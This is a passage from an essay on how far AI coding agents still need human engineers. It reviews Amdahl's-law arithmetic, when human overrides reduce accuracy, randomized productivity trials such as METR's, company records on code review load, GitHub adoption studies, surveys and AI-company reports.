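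Amdahl's law is a reason to expect slow change in uplift, but the table also shows how much a company could gain by removing the last human step. When agents are ten times faster than people, removing the last 1% of human work raises the overall speedup from 9.2 times to 10, which is hardly worth any risk. When they are 1,000 times faster, it raises the speedup from 91 times to 1,000. A company could use some of the time saved for further attempts and more testing, and might end up with a better product by the same deadline even if each attempt was worse than a supervised one.

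The economists Jones and Tonetti add a reason to switch from workers to machines early. If a machine takes over a task when it costs the same as a worker, the switch brings no immediate gain, but gains follow because performance on the task then improves as fast as the machine does.

Some companies already leave individual changes to agents. Verraes met participants who ran "dark factories", named after fully automated manufacturing plants, in which agents write and check software while people work almost only on improving the process. The participants said these were very hard to set up and needed highly skilled engineers. So agents in a dark factory work nearly alone on each change, but the quality of the result still depends on the people who designed the factory.

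Amdahl's law doesn't account for quality, and it treats the project as fixed. A team might use the time it saves to do the human part better. Amodei said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that if the remaining tasks determine the quality of the whole, people who can give them their full attention can become more valuable. In Gans's example, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents has more time for strategy. If the remaining tasks don't determine quality in this way, or demand doesn't grow, the job may shrink.

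Workers can become more valuable without their jobs becoming safer, though. Gans and Goldfarb find in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that partial automation can raise workers' income, but that companies may have to automate several tasks together, so change can come in jumps even while the technology improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar result about thresholds. If they are right, people could look indispensable and be paid accordingly until shortly before the phase ends.

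### When corrections start to do harm

Removing a person can also improve the decisions. Suppose an agent makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a change is ready for release, and an engineer can reverse any of them. Let d be the share of decisions that the engineer reverses, and q the share of those reversals that are right. Each right reversal corrects a mistake, and each wrong one introduces one. The engineer's net effect on accuracy is therefore dq − d(1 − q), or d(2q − 1), which is positive only if more than half of the reversals are right.

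If an agent is right 90% of the time, and an engineer reverses 8% of its decisions and is right in 75% of those cases, then out of 100 decisions the engineer corrects six mistakes and spoils two good decisions. Accuracy rises to 94%.

Now the company installs an agent that is right 99% of the time, and the engineer still reverses eight of every 100 decisions. The agent makes only one mistake in 100, so at most one reversal can be right and at least seven must be wrong. The reversals therefore lower accuracy by at least six points, to 93% at best. That is slightly worse than the team did with the previous agent, even though the new one is nine points more accurate.

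The natural reply is that people would notice this and override fewer decisions. If the engineer reversed only 0.8% of decisions and was still right in 75% of those cases, accuracy would rise from 99% to 99.4%. The engineer would still improve accuracy, but by only a tenth as much as before.

But it is hard to stay that accurate when mistakes are rare. With the older agent, the engineer caught six of ten mistakes and wrongly rejected two of 90 good decisions, or about 2.2%. If the engineer is as good at telling them apart with the newer agent, they will catch its single mistake 60% of the time and wrongly reject about 2.2 of its 99 good decisions. Reversals fall from 8 to 2.8 per 100 decisions, but they now lower accuracy by 1.6 points. To break even, the engineer would have to cut wrongful rejections from 2.2% of good decisions to about 0.6%.

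Learning to do that takes feedback, and in software it may take months to find out that a decision was wrong. Few companies can know their own q if they have no data on how many defects their reviewers catch. A more promising approach is to limit reversals to matters where a person knows something the agent doesn't. An accountant who rejects a change because it breaks a tax rule will probably be right far more often than an engineer who dislikes the look of the code.

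The calculation also counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. If an engineer wrongly rejects a good change, the agent can usually submit it again, whereas a bad change to a payment system may lose a lot of money. With the 99% agent, an engineer who catches the one mistake and raises seven false alarms is still worth having if a missed mistake does more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true for a payments company and probably not for someone building a prototype. But most of the harm from a false alarm is delay, and delay does more harm as agents get faster.

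## Randomized trials of developers with AI tools

Simply comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't can mislead about what AI adds, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. For example, keen or skilled people may have taken up the tools first. Comparing tasks done with and without AI has the same problem, since developers tend to give agents the jobs that agents do well.

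Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomized trial with social scientists, many of whom write code to analyse data. Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper. The paper also found that researchers who had taken up coding agents on their own produced more work than those who had not, and an automated grader scored their work higher. However, these early adopters were probably more productive to begin with.

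Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin flip decides who gets the AI, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

Researchers can randomize either people or tasks. If they randomize people, some developers get the tool for weeks or months and others don't. This captures everything the tool changes, including which jobs people take on. But some developers produce many times more than others, so detecting a moderate effect takes a very large sample. If researchers randomize tasks, every developer does some tasks with AI and some without, a design that *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls "interleaved". A few developers can then be enough, because researchers compare each developer's tasks with AI to the same developer's tasks without it. However, the result covers only the tasks that developers are willing to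 have randomly assigned.

### Early trials of code completion

The best-known early trial is reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. About half were randomly assigned to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggested code as they typed. Everyone could see the twelve automatic tests that defined success, and faster work earned more pay. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fits the data) from 21% to 89%.

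A small, self-contained task with visible tests suits AI unusually well. In a later trial at Google, developers were about 21% faster with AI (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*).

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers' ordinary work instead of a set task. They combined trials from 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials covered 4,867 developers, and those who got Copilot first were chosen at random. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The estimate was imprecise despite the large sample, and an increase of anywhere from about 6% to 46% would fit the data. At Microsoft, junior developers gained between 21% and 40%, depending on the measure of output, and senior developers between 7% and 16%. People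 usually cite this result to say that AI helps juniors most, but the differences were mostly not statistically significant.

Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too. The same problem later harmed METR's research much more.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR wanted to test AI on real work using a measure that AI could not inflate. Developers can raise their pull request count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, so METR defined each task before deciding whether the developer could use AI on it.

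For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for contributions.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If so, they could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The developers usually recorded their screens, sent each change for the project's normal review, and reported how long they had worked on it, including any revisions. METR paid them $150 an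 hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside economists predicted a 39% cut, and outside machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues reached the 19% figure after correcting for a chance difference in task difficulty. On a simple comparison of averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions.

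The gap between felt and measured speed may be the trial's most useful result. These developers were fairly good judges of their work in general, since their predicted task times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the work feel faster than it was. In the Copilot experiment, however, participants underestimated the benefit. They guessed that the tool had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. Researchers therefore can't correct people's reports of their own speed by subtracting a standard amount.

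### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is that the developers, who could always choose to work without AI, were too optimistic about it and kept using it when it was slowing them down.

Another explanation for the slowdown is that the developers already knew their code very well, which left less for AI to speed up. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. AI also seemed to perform poorly on such large and complicated projects. It was unreliable too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Finally, the AI had no access to knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, one developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility.

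The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other explanations. Developers may have overused AI because they were in an experiment, or done more than a task required because AI made it easy. They may also have lacked practice, although AI slowed those who had used Cursor before about as much as the rest. Waiting for the AI took only about 4% of their time. The evidence went against the remaining six explanations, which included cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. These findings are suggestive at best, because 16 developers are too few for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

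The explanations based on familiarity and unwritten knowledge support the view that insiders know things agents don't. Newer models can fix unreliability, though, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about developers today. Taken literally, a slowdown would mean that the centaur phase had not begun for this kind of work, because the team (T) did worse than the person alone (H). But a team that knew when not to use AI would have done at least as well as the person alone, and METR estimated that some of the 16 developers worked faster with it.

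### The follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with the same basic design. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The trial covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimates but calls them an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

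| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial (early 2025) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned (from August 2025) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newly recruited (from August 2025) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR (2026) still thought, mainly because of conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

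The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the trial because they would have had to do half their work without it. These developers expected the most from AI, so the speedup measured without them is probably too low.

Those who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take 2 hours either way. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer withheld the long task, the trial would show no saving.

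METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. The cut probably led more of them to refuse to take part or to withhold tasks, so it too would make the speedup look smaller. It also makes the two trials harder to compare.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. If they mostly abandoned long tasks, the measured average time without AI is too short, and the trial again understates the speedup.

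Agents also made it hard to record time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. The reported time for a task done with AI could be too long if the developer counted the whole period, or too short if they left out the minutes spent checking on the agent. Some participants also said that the quality of their code, or how much testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they had used AI, which could bias the result in either direction.

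Some developers had also started switching to tasks that suited agents, which could make AI look more valuable than it is. If an agent saves ten hours on a job that nobody would have done by hand, the developer gains something, but less than ten hours' worth.

METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the speedup, which seems right. It thought that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the most active users of AI, who are among the most relevant here because the centaur phase depends on what the best teams can do.

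### How much the effect varied

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post based on data METR published, estimated a speedup of 6% across all developers. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up most, even though those in the first trial badly misjudged how much it helped. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%, though the highest result in a group is usually partly due to luck.

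TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing data by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains. This raised the estimated speedup to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and did not present the figure as a best guess. It could still be too low, because the tasks that developers withheld may have been unlike any they submitted.

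### Later trials of agents

METR has since turned to other methods, including a survey and a pilot with fixed tasks. If researchers set the tasks, developers can't withhold the ones they would hate to do without AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a fixed-task experiment at a company. Some developers worked with an agent in the morning and without AI in the afternoon, others did the reverse, and on a second day the groups swapped. The experiment had too few developers to support general conclusions.

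It has also become difficult to keep a control group without an agent, because its members can usually find AI elsewhere. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, 42% of those who received Claude Code used AI for data analysis, as did 35% of the control group. A trial with such a small difference in use will miss much of what agents can do.

Other trials have measured how well people understand the code they produce with AI. This understanding affects how long the centaur phase lasts, because people can correct an agent only if they understand what it has done. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

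The students with the agent finished sooner and built more accurate games, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did only slightly better, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent tended to do worse.

In the same trial, students who knew more about web programming built more accurate games with the chatbot, but prior knowledge made no clear difference with the agent because almost everyone scored highly. That would be expected if agents alone (A) had nearly caught up with human-led teams (T) on small, fully specified tasks, but the trial can't confirm this because no agent worked alone. The agent used GPT-4.1, which was an old model when the results came out in July 2026.

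An earlier Anthropic trial also suggests that engineers learn less when they use AI. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, 52 engineers learned a new programming library, some with AI and some without. Those with AI finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others.

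Code written with AI isn't necessarily worse. Borg (2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, in which some people extended programs that others had written. They worked without AI, and were modestly faster if the original author had used an AI assistant. So using AI may leave developers with a poorer understanding of their own code, even if other people can work with it. If that also happens to professionals who supervise agents for years, the period when people working with agents do software engineering best could end sooner, because people would get worse at catching mistakes while agents made fewer of them.

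### What a speedup leaves open

All these trials compare people who have an AI tool with people who have a weaker one or none, so even a very large speedup doesn't show whether the agents still needed the people. A developer who finishes a 20-hour task in two hours may have spent that time steering the agent away from serious mistakes, or may have typed one instruction and accepted the result later.

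Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence about agents working alone on several of the same projects. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right, but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

A trial could compare agents alone with human-led teams by randomly deciding whether a developer may guide and correct the agent or must submit its work unchanged. Nobody would have to go back to coding by hand, so people who rely on AI should be easier to recruit. But developers would probably withhold tasks they didn't trust an agent to do alone, which would make the agents look better than they are.

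## Company records, code repositories and surveys

Developers have become reluctant to give up AI for a trial, but researchers can also study existing records. Companies and open-source projects adopted agents at different times, and the software they use to organise their work logged what they did before and after. These logs cover far more people than any trial and follow each code change through review and into the finished product, but the adopters were not chosen at random.

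### Comparing before and after

Suppose the online shop adopts agents in June, and its engineers go from 100 pull requests a month to 130. Meanwhile, a similar company without agents goes from 100 to 110. The best estimate of the agents' effect is then 20 extra pull requests a month, because the shop would probably have gained the other ten anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If many companies adopt agents at different times, late adopters can serve as the comparison for early ones.

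The method assumes that the two companies would have followed the same trend if the shop had never adopted agents. Researchers can check whether they did so before June, but a match would only support the assumption, not prove it. For example, the shop may have bought the agents because it was about to rebuild its checkout, which would have produced many pull requests even without agents.

### What happened at 718 companies

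*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applied this method to 718 companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August version covers some 300 million events, such as code changes, tickets and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026. Before adopting a new AI tool, a company usually needs security and legal approval and often runs a pilot. Chen and Stratton, both Harvard economists, argue that the length of this process has little to do with how fast the company is growing. That is plausible, though a company that speeds up its approvals may also be speeding up other work.

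Companies that adopted agents added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, but the number of tickets they closed hardly changed. A ticket is a request for a piece of work, such as a bug fix, in a tracking program like Jira. It closes once the work is in the live product, so closed tickets are a better measure of finished software than lines of code. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in closed tickets. They also checked whether teams had moved on to bigger tickets, by predicting how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no sign of it.

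Much of the extra code was held up in review. According to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, the time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49%. The share of pull requests where reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request.

These effects multiply. Suppose a team used to receive 100 pull requests a month and send 15 back. With agents, it receives 123 and sends back almost 30% of them, or about 36. The team then has well over twice as many pull requests to review again, although it receives only 23% more.

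Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, and the finding that companies close no more tickets may no longer hold. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new estimates:

| Change after adopting agents | August version (718 companies, data to March 2026) | November version (655 companies, data to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
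| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Tickets closed | No significant change | +14%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% until merging | +56% until approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The new estimate for tickets is above the 12% that the earlier version had ruled out. Newer agents may be producing better code, or teams may have learned to use them. But the sample of companies also changed, and the estimate is borderline and could easily shrink again. Even if the estimate is right, finished work rose only about a third as much as code did.

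Woodruff, who writes a newsletter about software, had claimed a few days earlier that teams swamped with code mostly approve it without proper review. The new data changed Woodruff's mind. Reviewers at these companies spent 59% longer on a pull request once they had started it than they did before, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff concludes that slow review is an effective safeguard, but adds that companies that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

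If agents' code was worse and bug reports didn't rise, reviewers probably caught many of the extra mistakes. But Chen and Stratton infer the drop in quality from a model and reviewers' behavior, and reviewers might also have asked for more changes because they trusted agents less than colleagues.

The records also can't show what would have happened without human reviewers, because people still did most of the reviewing. About 80% of the companies had some AI review tool by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments, according to Slashdot. Comparing the companies that rely most on AI review with those that rely least would come closer to a test of agents alone (A) against human-led teams (T).

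The revised paper also estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 23%, while labour spent on review rose by 43%. On these figures, an engineer who used to code for 20 hours a week and review for five would now code for about 15½ hours and review for just over seven. That saves about two and a half hours a week, but review's share of the remaining time rises from a fifth to almost a third. Companies can't easily reduce each engineer's review load by hiring, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews.

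Chen and Stratton also use their model to project software output over the next five years. If review stays as slow as it is now, output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises 341%. The model simplifies a great deal, but the size of the gap suggests companies will want to take people out of review whether or not agents are ready to replace them.

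### From lines of code to releases

The same loss between writing code and finishing software appears among individual developers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. So many developers now use AI privately that apparent non-users make a poor comparison group. The researchers therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Anything else that changed during that year could look like an effect of AI, so they checked their method by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

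Researchers estimated the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own until a task is done. Developers with all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

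The comparison between commits and releases is slightly unfair. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. The rise in releases therefore comes from autocomplete, which added 10%, and agents that work alongside developers, which added 20%. The gap is still large, because those two kinds of tool together raised commits by 140%.

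Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low.

Suppose code and human effort matter equally at the review stage, and *x* times as much code arrives while human effort stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the stage's output rises by a factor of ((x⁻³ + 1)/2)^(−1/3). Twice as much code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%, which is close to the most that any amount of extra code could achieve.

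This estimate describes how developers worked with the tools of 2022 to 2026, and it could change quickly. Demirer and colleagues say future gains depend partly on whether AI can write code that needs less review or take over later stages.

The gains shrink again when measured by how much people use the software. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a broad increase since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them.

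If the problem is that developers are building things nobody wants, making code easier to produce will not help, but someone who understands the customers might. But people presumably chose to build most of these apps, so the figures are little evidence that people are good at deciding what to build.

### Speed and quality in open-source projects

Anyone can inspect the code of an open-source project, so researchers can see how agents change it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, which in most cases came in the spring or summer of 2025. It matched these projects with others that had a similar history and used the same programming language.

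The effect on speed depended on whether a project had used AI before. In 401 projects with no visible trace of AI code editors, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 projects that had already used such an editor, neither changed significantly. Those projects were larger and more popular, which may have made it harder to merge agents' work quickly. The researchers also had only 73 projects to compare them with.

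The gains in the first group are probably overstated. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, which leaves out projects that tried an agent once and gave up, or that became inactive soon afterwards. They did not apply a similar requirement to the comparison projects.

The code also became harder to maintain. After adoption, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns gave about 18% more warnings, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%. The amount of duplicated code hardly changed, so the problem seems to be tangled code more than copied code. Agents may not have caused all of the added complexity, because in the projects that already used AI editors, the code was significantly more complex than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request.

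A University of Chicago study of Cursor's agent is more favourable. LeadDev reports that companies that made the agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than companies that didn't, with no significant rise in the share of changes that developers soon had to undo. The comparison covers only 24 companies with the agent and eight without. Both findings could be right, because developers undo changes that visibly break something, and tangled code causes no trouble until someone has to alter it, perhaps a year later.

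The effect of tangled code on the length of the phase depends on who will have to work with it. If people do, it will slow them down and make their reviews less reliable. Agents may cope with it better, or they may make more mistakes in it, as people do. The study did not measure how well agents work with tangled code.

### How far agents have spread

Agents often leave traces, such as a file of instructions for them or a line naming them as co-author of a commit. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for these traces in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted agents by February 2026. Large, mature projects had adopted agents about as often as small ones. The true figure may be higher, because developers can switch the traces off.

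Projects that adopt agents can still use them very little, though. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) covers 2,361 popular projects that received pull requests from agents between May and July 2025. The typical project received only one or two of these pull requests in the three months. In 42% of the projects, fewer than one in 20 contributors took part in any work with agents.

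In the most common arrangement, one person reviewed the agent's work and changed it if necessary. The categories Raida compared all include a human reviewer, so they do not show how often projects accepted an agent's work without review. The figures are also more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which open-source maintainers merged 84% of 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. By contrast, the maintainers in METR's test would have rejected about half of the patches that agents wrote alone.

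One likely reason for the difference is that the developers chose suitable tasks and corrected the agent before anyone else saw the result. If so, T was well above A on such tasks in 2025. But the agents, tasks and projects all differed, so the gap between the two figures does not measure what the developers added.

### How much human effort the code represents

Another approach is to estimate how long finished code would have taken to write without AI. Epoch AI did this for the public code of OpenAI's Codex. The engineers were building an AI product, but the method would work for any project with public records.

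Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how many hours an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would have needed for each of 7,524 merged pull requests. It took the middle estimate for each and added up the hours for each working day of 41 core contributors. The share of days totaling at least 24 hours, more than anyone could have done by hand, rose from below 1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. About three in four days still came to under 12 hours.

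Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. Suppose an agent writes a set of tests that would take 15 hours by hand. An engineer without an agent might have written only a few essential tests in an hour and a half. The estimate would be 15 hours, but the agent saved at most an hour and a half.

Amy Deng at METR developed the method for transcripts, which are full records of what an agent did in a session. Estimates from transcripts are an upper limit for the same reason. According to Epoch AI, METR found that the models' estimates were within a factor of two or three of people's own. That check doesn't apply to the Codex figures, because for those the models saw only the changes and their descriptions. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was two and a half times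 the lowest.

Neither kind of estimate shows how much the engineer contributed, though transcripts could help with that, because they record every instruction and correction.

### What workers say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked mainly about the value of their work rather than their speed, because the two can differ. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but this adds little value if the project barely needed a dashboard.

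METR asked respondents in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work. For example, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value as without AI, while the median gain in speed was threefold. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

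METR is cautious about these answers, partly because developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Its own employees, who know that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It thought agents were doing an impressive quantity of useful work in only one of the seven cases, and even then it suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

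The sample is also a problem, because METR found many respondents through GitHub, universities, social media and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer, the medians are too high for technical workers in general, though they may be less misleading for the skilled, committed users who matter most for T.

Larger surveys also find that people feel more productive. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* cites a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a research team at Google. Of the respondents, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% said it had made them more productive. The article also describes studies in which developers using AI released more software but worked longer hours and had to fix problems after the code went live.

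The reported doubling in the value of people's work is much larger than the 14% rise in closed tickets, but the two figures measure different things. The 14% figure averages over everyone at a company that bought agents, including people who rarely used them. An engineer may also produce twice as much while the company finishes only slightly more, because the extra work is waiting for a colleague to review it. Respondents may have counted the work they produced but not the work they created for others. These differences probably explain much of the gap, and METR's own doubts suggest that exaggeration explains some of the rest.

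Like the trials, these surveys compare people who have AI with people who don't. Researchers could also ask people how much of the value of last month's work would have remained if the agents had received the same goals and nobody had corrected them. People might overestimate their own contribution, but their answers over several years would at least show whether they thought it was shrinking.

### What is left for people to do

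Part of people's work with agents is supplying knowledge that the agent lacks. Robbes and colleagues describe a study in which researchers watched 19 developers work with Cursor. Developers who handed over a whole task at once were less successful than those who split it into smaller ones. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked knowledge specific to the project, and it did better when the developer supplied it.

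Developers are now writing some of that knowledge down. About 12% of the projects that Robbes and colleagues examined contained files that configure agents or give them instructions, such as how to run the tests or which conventions to follow. These files give agents some of the advantage that the team had.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. If so, many companies could get more from the agents they already have, and the best human-led teams may be well ahead of the average in the company records. That would raise T even if the models did not improve. But reorganising around agents may also make it easier for a company to let them work without people later.

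The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment, though their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 14%. Companies that need people to review more code have at least one reason to keep them.

On the whole, the records suggest that in ordinary companies T was still above A in mid-2026. Agents were writing much of the code, but reviewers were spending more time on it and asking for more changes. If A were close to T, reviewers would probably find less and less to correct. This evidence is indirect, though, and it lags behind the technology because the company estimates average over the whole period since each company adopted agents, which gives the newest models little weight.

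Faster review would not by itself show that agents had caught up. Woodruff points out that a company can shorten review times by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by letting one model approve another's work, and that both approaches look the same on a manager's dashboard. To tell them apart, the company would have to wait months and count the faults customers found.

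## Evidence from inside AI companies

Records from ordinary companies lag behind the technology, but the companies that develop AI models use them before anyone else. They also have an unusual reason to remove human steps, because faster development gives them better agents, which may speed up development again. Their engineers often build tools for colleagues rather than distant customers, so an agent is less likely to misunderstand what the users want. If agents alone (A) catch up with human-led teams (T) anywhere, they will probably do so at these companies first.

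However, developing a model also takes research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Agents could need people for this research long after they can do the engineering alone. Evidence about the pace of AI research may therefore make the centaur phase in software engineering look longer than it is.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes a disagreement about AI's growing role in research. Some observers see it as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an extension of ordinary software tools.

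### How much of the code AI writes

The figure companies publish most often is the share of code that AI writes. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by the time The Decoder published *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers then reviewed the AI-generated code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

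Anthropic also found that it merged eight times as many lines of code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, once guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

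METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If output depends equally on code and other work, it rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines with AI, though that estimate is very rough. Correcting for this lowers the factor to about 2. Some of the code may also be barely useful, such as a tool at METR that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's central estimate is a factor of 2.5, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis.

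Kwa also shows that the same eightfold increase in code fits two different ways of working. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers may be coding about 23 times as fast but spending only 17% of their time on it. If it is a good substitute, they may be coding about four times as fast and doing little else. Research output rises close to threefold in both cases. So the amount of code can't show whether people have moved from writing it to directing it, but a record of how they spend their time could.

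In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

### What staff still do

Anthropic distinguishes three levels of responsibility. A junior engineer might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one might decide what the team should build next. According to Anthropic, Claude can handle the first two kinds of work but is still much worse than people at the third.

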